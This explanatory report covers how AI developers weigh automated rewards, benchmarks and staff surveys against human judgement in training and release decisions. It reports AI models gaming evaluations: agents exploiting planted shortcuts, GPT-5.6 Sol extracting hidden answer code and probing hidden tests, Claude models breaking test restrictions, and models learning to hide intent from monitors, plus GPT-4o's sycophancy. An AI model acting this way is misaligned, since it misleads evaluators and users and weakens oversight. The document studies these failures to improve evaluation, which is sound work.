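Agents that cheat often show in their transcripts that they are aware of the problem. In the machine-learning tasks designed by Prasad and colleagues, which contained planted shortcuts, two model judges looked for cheating. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as cheating showed this awareness, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. The judges could also see scores on a hidden test set without the shortcuts. On classification tasks, the median drop from public to hidden accuracy was 25 percentage points in the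 cheating runs, compared with half a point in the others.

But reviewers can disagree about what counts as cheating. On the task where the data contained nothing to learn, one judge classified 11.7% of runs as cheating and the other 21.0%. A random sample as small as 50 transcripts can also easily miss rare hacks.

A developer should hesitate before adding the reviewers' verdicts to the reward, because the model may learn to hide problems from the reviewers, who would then be less likely to catch the next one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of models' reasoning taught the models to hide their intent.

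### What fallback can mean in a training run

The experiments by Wang and colleagues were small by industry standards, but each run generated about 307,000 answers (600 steps, 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). With 500 labels, people could judge only 0.16% of them. When training falls back to human judgement, people therefore usually decide what happens to the run rather than replace each reward with their own judgement.

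The developer can stop early and keep the best checkpoint so far. In the example, returning to checkpoint 2 recovers the 71% win rate but gives up anything useful the model learned later. This works only if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints and judges them by something other than the reward score, which is highest at checkpoint 5.

To continue training, the developer can collect labels on the model's latest answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the possible gain if each refitted reward model is as good as the first and the distances add up. With the values above, one run to d = 8 raises the gold score by 0.67, while four rounds of d = 2, each with a fresh reward model, would raise it by 4 × 0.72, or 2.9.

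Gains in practice appear to be smaller. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Each used 1,000 prompts to generate new comparisons, which a large reward model judged in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank, but for most methods the improvements faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives.

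They also found that restarting from the original model was the most robust option, although it discards earlier progress. Runs that continued from a later model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a developer who refits the reward after checkpoint 5 should be wary of continuing from there. The models had only 410 million parameters, and larger ones may recover better.

The developer's 500 labels may not be enough to refit a reward model on their own. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding the 500 labels to a large existing set is more realistic than starting over.

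Withdrawing a faulty task uses human judgement more efficiently than regrading its outputs, because one decision can remove thousands of bad rewards. If a coding test rejects correct programs, people only need to confirm that the test is wrong and take the task out of the run. Withdrawal doesn't undo earlier updates, so the developer should also consider returning to a checkpoint from before the task did much damage.

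When the triggers conflict, the developer can pause the run and investigate. At checkpoint 3, the distance limit and the transcript review have both fired, but the human win rate is still 70%. Collecting more preference labels wouldn't resolve the conflict, because detecting the small difference between checkpoints 2 and 3 would take about 9,000 direct comparisons. It would be more useful to find out why the reward model gives a higher score to the false claim of double-checking.

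### Trusted checks on a random share of answers

A developer can also audit a small share of answers during the run and replace their rewards with a trusted judge's scores. Wang and colleagues tested this with gold reward models as the judges. An audited answer received its gold score, minus a penalty if the ordinary reward model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit rate and the size of the penalty so that the average penalty stayed the same.

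For example, suppose an answer is overrated by 0.5 more than the tolerance. If 2% of answers are audited, the fine would be 50 × 0.5 = 25 points. If 20% are audited, it would be 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points.

| Audits | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Answers on which two reward models disagree | 73.1% |

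Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, partly because a few of the large ones dominated the updates. Targeted audits had the highest win rate, but the gain per audit was about the same as for random audits.

It is unclear whether people could replace the gold models. Even at the 2% rate, this small experiment would need about 6,100 human verdicts, which are less consistent than a reward model's. A budget of 500 labels is better used to detect when the learned reward fails than to correct it.

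### Choosing which comparisons people label before training

Developers make some fallback decisions earlier, when they build the reward model's training set. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed HyPER, a method that assigns some comparisons to people and others to a language model. They collected MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons labeled by both paid online raters and GPT-4.

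HyPER predicts how good a reward model will be if people label a particular selection of comparisons. According to Miranda's blog post *Hybrid preferences* (2024), the predictor's inputs are counts of how many of those comparisons have certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. The researchers trained reward models on different mixes of labels, tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, and fitted a quadratic regression to the results. They could then simulate many other mixes and choose the one with the best predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

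Reward models trained on the chosen mixes scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on labels from only people or only a language model, and the method also worked on other preference datasets. On MultiPref, a reward model trained with human labels on about 37% of the comparisons and GPT-4 labels on the rest beat one trained entirely on human labels. So some human labels were worse than GPT-4's for this purpose, as well as more expensive.

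Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need human labels, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. In the fallback experiments on low-confidence questions, people also often did no better than the model on the hardest cases.

HyPER optimizes for accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but a reward model can score well there and still be easy to exploit. When the researchers used their reward models to choose the best of several answers, the advantage shrank to 2% to 3%. HyPER also chooses labels before training begins, so it can't cover kinds of answer that appear only later. A developer could rerun it on new answers at each refit, but the published results don't include a test of this.

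### Escalating uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to decide during training when to stop relying on the learned reward. A fast reward model compares pairs of answers, and the pairs it is uncertain about go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict. The training update uses DeepSeek-R1's verdict for those pairs and the reward model's for the rest.

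The reward model may be uncertain about a pair of answers for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, in which case a stronger judge has little to add, or the pair may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case a judge with broader knowledge may help. The router uses only the second kind of uncertainty, which it estimates from how far the pair's internal representation lies from the training examples.

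On RewardBench, choosing pairs this way was more accurate than sending the same number at random.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The benefits in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1. Sending about as many pairs at random gave 28.5%. Strong models also judge the answers on Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how much people would prefer the new answers.

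The router escalates pairs to another model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than to a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their labels to the preference data, but they did not test this. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with people throughout would be impractical. In the run with the most targeted calls, the router sent it 21,363 pairs. A rater spending one minute on each would need about 356 hours, and training would have to wait for the verdicts.

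As an independent check, the developer could still have people label 250 random pairs that the router sent to DeepSeek-R1 and 250 that it didn't. The first set would show whether people are more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 when the reward model is uncertain. The second would reveal the reward model's confident errors, which the router doesn't send to DeepSeek-R1. Human labels might be especially useful where DeepSeek-R1 is no more accurate than the reward model. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 95.5% of pairs and the reward model on 95.8%.

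*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* describes a related method that picks one of several reward models for each prompt and updates its choices as training proceeds. The paper reports better results than combining the reward models. But because the updates depend on the reward models' scores, the method would not correct an error they all share.

### What developers have published

Developers describe updating their reward models. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta says that collecting preference data helped keep its reward model accurate for the latest version of the language model. Wolf and colleagues say that repeated rounds of labelling and refitting are widespread in industry.

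No developer appears to have published a rule for when to stop relying on a learned reward, such as the drop in human win rate or the share of flagged transcripts at which a run must stop. Little public evidence exists for choosing these thresholds, because most experiments on over-optimisation use small models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. For now, developers have to set thresholds from their own trial runs.

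## When tests are broken, saturated or contradicted by expert testers

After training, developers choose again between automated signals and human judgement when they test the finished model and decide whether to release it. They often have to decide whether to trust an entire benchmark, because a faulty one gives misleading scores for every model tested on it.

### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

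SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing the faulty ones. Developers soon reported scores on it routinely.

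By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit. The researchers picked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

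The most common fault was a test that rejects correct solutions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out. In one case, the original programmer fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

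The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that the engineers reviewed. Those 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and the engineers did not review the other 362. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct solutions but tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because models pass those.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost nothing left to gain. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorised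 material. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, another automated benchmark built in a similar way from past changes to software projects. About five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement. In another review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis.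 Forming a view first is a sensible precaution, because the raters in the fallback experiments often adopted a model's wrong suggestions.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | SWE-bench Pro, five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Why these tasks | o3 often failed them | A filter flagged them | A filter flagged them |
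| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro covered the same 286 tasks, so the gap between 200 and 249 comes entirely from how the reviewers judged them. Reviewers often have to decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The engineers were stricter and more often objected to tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which they chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

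The figure of 249 also depends on how OpenAI combined the engineers' verdicts. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label, so if OpenAI had gone by the most common label, it would apparently have counted all 286 as broken, or 39.1% of the benchmark.

All of these shares assume that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound, although neither review covered them. If 5% of them were broken, there would be about 22 more broken tasks. A small audit could have tested this assumption. If engineers had reviewed 60 random unflagged tasks and found no faults, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

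Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must pass at least 56. Tests that let incomplete fixes through explain some of these passes but probably not all, because the engineers found this to be the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the other cases, the models may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them from training.

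Human review did not permanently fix either benchmark. Three engineers had already examined every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 faulty ones remained. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing where models kept failing. The work is labor-intensive, since reviewing 286 tasks five times each takes 1,430 reviews, but each correction makes the scores more accurate for every model tested afterwards.

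### One cheating model with three scores

Even a sound task gives a misleading result if the model cheats on it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

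METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

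| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's estimated time horizon can depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the estimated time horizon exceeds 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

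All three estimates depend on human decisions about what each task forbids and how hard to look for violations, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. The evaluator must then decide how to score detected cheats. None of the three treatments shows whether the model could have done the task honestly, which is the important question for a safety assessment. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that copies an answer might also have been able to work it out. In a test for dangerous capabilities, understating ability is more dangerous than overstating it. Counting cheating as success gives finding an answer key the same credit as days of engineering. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

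METR did not accept any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It fell back on its own judgement, using other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement still relied on automated scores, some of them from the company whose model was being tested.

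OpenAI also had to approve the publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A lower cheating rate in the next model wouldn't necessarily make its score more reliable. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

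Anthropic has had a similar problem. The system card for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, a report released with the model, explains why the company dropped two versions of a test in which models make a piece of code run faster. Models broke the restrictions on how they could do this, and the grader accepted the results. The high scores reflected a mixture of skill and willingness to break the rules, and Anthropic's staff noticed only because they read the transcripts.

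### When a high score no longer rules out danger

A test can also stop being useful even though it scores every answer correctly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which the company must take further precautions. A model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic used tasks lasting hours or days to rule out that a model had reached the threshold of being able to do a whole job. A model that can't do these tasks can't do the job, so a low score is strong evidence that it is below the threshold. A high score is much less informative, because the job also requires weeks of self-directed work and cooperation with colleagues.

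Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of the tests. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model scored 0.612 on one set of research tasks, just above 0.6, the score below which Anthropic could confidently rule out the threshold. The model made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with four times for an expert's solution. In the code-speed test, where Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold gain represents 40 hours of expert work, the model's best gain was 427-fold with an experimental set-up and 190-fold with the standard one. The result therefore depended partly on the software around the model.

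It did not pass every test. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic used for a lower threshold, it solved an average of 21.24 and needed more than 22.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 21. Anthropic describes these 45 problems as valid, but OpenAI, in an audit published the same month, found faults in most of the problems it reviewed from the same benchmark. It is unclear how many of the 45 problems were in that audit. Still, when successive models score just below a threshold, the scores may reflect the limits of the test rather than those of the models.

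Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out AI R&D-4. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to find that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

### The two staff surveys

Anthropic had already used a survey for Opus 4.5, but changed both the participants and the main question for Opus 4.6.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
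| Participants | 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 16 technical staff, including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles |
| Main question | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Is it more likely than not that, within three months, better software and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
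| Rule set in advance for ruling out the threshold | Fewer than half answer yes, and the median estimated productivity boost is below 3× | None |
| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

The rule for Opus 4.5 was lenient: even if eight of the 18 participants had said the model could replace a junior researcher, the survey would still have ruled out that it could. One outside critic objected that a yes from even a quarter of the staff would have been substantial evidence that the model might be over the threshold. The critic agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of other evidence, such as METR's time horizons and the modest progress expected since earlier models. The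 critic also proposed harder tests, using tasks that take a person a week or two, and asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey questions and give participants longer access to the model.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore reported 0 out of 16, but it expects such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future.

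Anthropic says it relies on staff partly because measuring how much a model helps with real research might be cheaper and more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks that represents the whole job. Participants also described problems that the tests could miss, such as difficulty revising plans and keeping track of large codebases. Choosing participants involves a trade-off because heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

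Besides the surveys, Anthropic examined its internal use of Claude Code and found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

Anthropic also tried to make the decision depend less on this judgement. The main extra requirement for a model above the AI R&D-4 threshold was a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from a model that pursues its own goals. Anthropic promised to publish a report to that standard for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. If the arguments in these reports are good, this reduces the harm from a wrong survey result and makes weak evidence easier to accept.

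### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the same survey, which Anthropic also used to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's main criticism is that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 45% and at 1% had to choose the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

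METR also identified several features of the survey that could have led to answers implying less risk. The title referred to the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Suppose two people mistakenly answer "likely" and two others mistakenly answer "unlikely". Following up only with the first two can correct their mistakes but not the others, which shifts the result towards low risk. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that they put strong pressure on anyone.

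The result of 0 out of 16 was also inaccurate. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people never directly gave a new answer to the question. In METR's view, the accurate description is that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

The small number of participants also limits the evidence. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff and all had answered no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it would not show whether that opinion is correct. METR came to doubt that people are well calibrated on such questions because of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Unlike the fact-checking experiments, this survey has no verified answers to check against, so nobody knows how accurate the staff are or whether they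 are more accurate than the tests their judgement replaced.

METR also questioned the threshold itself. AI could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing researchers, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. A survey about complete replacement could miss that risk even if every answer were correct.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original Risk Report. The public use came after release, so it could not have supported the original decision.

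METR suggests using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give any percentage. It also recommends tracking other signs of faster progress, such as improvements in algorithms. METR's review was itself limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not and made no redactions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, takes a similar position in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agrees with releasing the model under the existing safeguards but says the system for making such decisions has broken down.

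### Trials that measure people's performance

Anthropic's biological tests involve people in another way. In one trial, experts with doctorates had to work out a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus, and graders counted the critical errors in their plans. The trial measured what the participants could do with the model's help, so they did not have to estimate its abilities.

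The protocols written with help from Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, well above Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 for ruling out the higher danger level. Those written with help from Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but the participants had four days instead of three, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

People still had to choose the limit. Anthropic lowered it from 4.5 errors to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice, so a model now has to be more helpful before it counts as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 would have been on the safe side of either limit. A comparable trial for AI research would be harder to run because the relevant work takes weeks, but it would provide evidence that doesn't depend on employees' forecasts.

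### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to survey staff for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The independent summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model saturated all the task-based tests of automated research and that 1 of 18 participants thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that its threat model for automated research didn't apply, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

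Anthropic used more kinds of evidence this time. The system card's contents list also includes examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research staff, outside testing, and the trend in overall capability scores. According to the summary, that trend had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, which Anthropic attributed to human research. Deciding how much of the change came from people rather than AI also requires judgement.

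Mowshowitz objected, in one reader's paraphrase, that this evidence was consistent with a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Examples of failure show that a model isn't a perfect substitute, but human researchers also make mistakes. If a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, a list of its weaknesses isn't enough unless an entry-level researcher would do better on the same work.

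More recently, Anthropic has relied partly on comparisons with earlier models. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic considers how the model changes the analysis in its latest Risk Report. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, Anthropic says the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

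Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work and is reasonable if the new model is no more capable. But any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one. The comparison also requires tests that can still distinguish the two models, which saturated tests can't do. If developers compare each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could take them past a threshold without anyone noticing. Partly for this reason, Anthropic declined to treat one biology test as strong evidence in the Opus 4.6 card.

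Anthropic also still uses human judgement in its chemical and biological assessments. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not functionally replace rare experts.

### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI prepared its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, the automated test results conflicted with the impressions of some expert testers, though the tests were neither broken nor saturated. At the time, OpenAI checked updates with automated evaluations, safety tests, trials with a small number of users, and what staff called "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers used the model and judged whether it behaved as it should.

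OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI said it launched despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded positively.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

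OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let users volunteer to try a model before launch.

### What the GPT-4o case proves

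The case is strong evidence that good test results and satisfied users are not enough. No launch test measured sycophancy, so good results could not rule it out. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used as a reward signal in training. If users tend to reward flattery, training makes the model more flattering, and this then looks like an improvement in the trial.

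The user trial also relied on human judgement. Users reported whether they liked particular answers, while the expert testers compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles. A developer who falls back on human judgement also has to choose whom to ask and what to ask them.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence that expert testers should be able to overrule good test results. The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI connected their unease with sycophancy only after the launch had gone wrong. The testers may have noticed the flattery without recognising it, or disliked something unrelated.

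Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and the testers object to 8 of those 10. If they also object to 27 of the 90 sound updates, 8 of their 35 objections, or 23%, point to a serious fault. If they object to 9 of the sound updates instead, the figure is 8 of 17, or 47%, and the GPT-4o case is compatible with either percentage.

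A developer can't learn how often testers raise false alarms by studying launches that go wrong, because false alarms rarely become public. Blocking every update that worries a tester would also hide false alarms, since the developer would never see how the blocked updates performed.

Testers' objections can be worth acting on even if most are false alarms. If an objection has a 23% chance of being right, a short delay is worthwhile when it would prevent the harm and is itself less than about a quarter as harmful as releasing a faulty model. The developer can use the delay to turn the testers' vague impression into a test. It could ask them for examples that bothered them, write similar prompts, and collect human labels on answers from the old and new models. For GPT-4o, a few hundred prompts in which a user expresses doubt, anger or a mistaken belief might have revealed the problem.

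OpenAI has not published a rule for how strong a tester's concern must be to block a launch. With or without such a rule, a developer could record every objection before release and check later whether it identified a real fault. After enough launches, the developer could estimate how often its testers are right.

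## What discretion costs in consistency

When a developer relies on testers' judgement, the verdicts depend on which testers it asks and when. Human judges have discretion wherever no rule settles the verdict, and two careful people can use that discretion differently. Model judges also vary between runs, but a developer can keep the model and prompt fixed and rerun them on old answers, which it can't do with people.

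Suppose people score answers from 0 to 100. Discretion can then cost the developer consistency in four ways.

- Raters differ from one another. One gives an answer 70 and another gives it 55.
- One rater differs from day to day. The same person gives the answer 70 on Monday and 62 on Thursday.
- Standards drift. Raters who see better answers every month come to expect more, so an answer that earned 70 in January earns 63 in June.
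- Scores from before and after a switch stop being comparable. A model judge gave last year's model 74 and people give this year's model 70. The new model may be worse, or the people may just be stricter.

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case and names three kinds. Level noise comes from some raters being harsher than others overall. Pattern noise comes from raters reacting differently to particular cases, as when a generally lenient rater is strict about medical answers. Occasion noise is one person's variation from day to day. Drift differs from all three because it moves scores in one direction. If every rater drifts together, the result is a changing bias.

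### How many raters replace a biased judge

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors spread around that average. Together they determine the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose an automated judge scores every answer exactly 4 points too high, so its mean squared error is 16. Human raters are right on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 10, so a single rater's mean squared error is 100. Averaging k independent raters reduces this to 100/k. The average of six raters is therefore slightly less accurate than the judge (16.7), and the average of seven is slightly more accurate (14.3).

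This calculation assumes that the raters share no bias, because averaging people, like averaging model judges, doesn't remove an error they share.

| Raters averaged | Error if raters share no bias | Error if they share a 3-point bias | Error if they share a 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 109 | 125 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 26 |

If the raters share a bias of 3 points, it takes 15 of them to beat the judge's 16, and if they share a bias of 5 points, no number of raters is enough.

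Averaging two scores reduces noise much more when they come from different raters than when they come from the same one. Suppose a single score has a variance of 100, with 36 from level noise, 48 from pattern noise and 16 from occasion noise. Adding a second score from the same rater halves only the occasion noise, which leaves a variance of 92. Adding a score from a second rater instead halves all three, which leaves 50.

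The break-even point of six to seven raters applies to the score of a single answer. If the developer wants a model's average over 100 answers and a different rater scores each one, the raters' noise adds a variance of 1 to that average, while the judge's squared bias is still 16, so one rater per answer is enough. But if one rater scores all 100 answers, that rater's harshness affects every score, and the variance rises to 36.6. The developer should spread each model's answers across many raters at random.

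Ranking models is easier for a biased judge than scoring them. A judge that gives both models 4 extra points still gets the difference between them exactly right. When two human raters each score one answer, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the same rater scores both answers, the rater's harshness cancels out and the standard deviation falls to about 11. This is one advantage of asking raters to choose between two answers, as the developer with 500 labels does.

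A steady bias matters when the developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. If a judge scores every model four points too high, a model that deserves 78 gets 82 and passes a test that requires 80.

### How closely people agree

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether AI models noticed that something was missing. Two independent clinicians judged the same 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%, and they agreed on 37 of the 50. These figures imply that the lenient clinician passed 11 responses that the strict one failed, while the strict one passed only two that the lenient one failed. Most of their disagreement was therefore level noise, a difference in how strict they were overall.

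Two people who pass most responses will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the clinicians had passed 52% and 70% of the responses at random, they would have agreed on 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.30, or 50.8%, of them. They actually agreed on 74%, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.74 − 0.508)/(1 − 0.508), or 0.47.

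Several other studies compared people with one another and with model judges. In *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people decided whether an AI agent responded appropriately at a point where an earlier agent had gone wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled how models respond when users challenge them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checked responses against specific rules in a rubric, and in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts rated models' proposed laws on three qualities.

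| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between model judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Afrasyab | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.84 |

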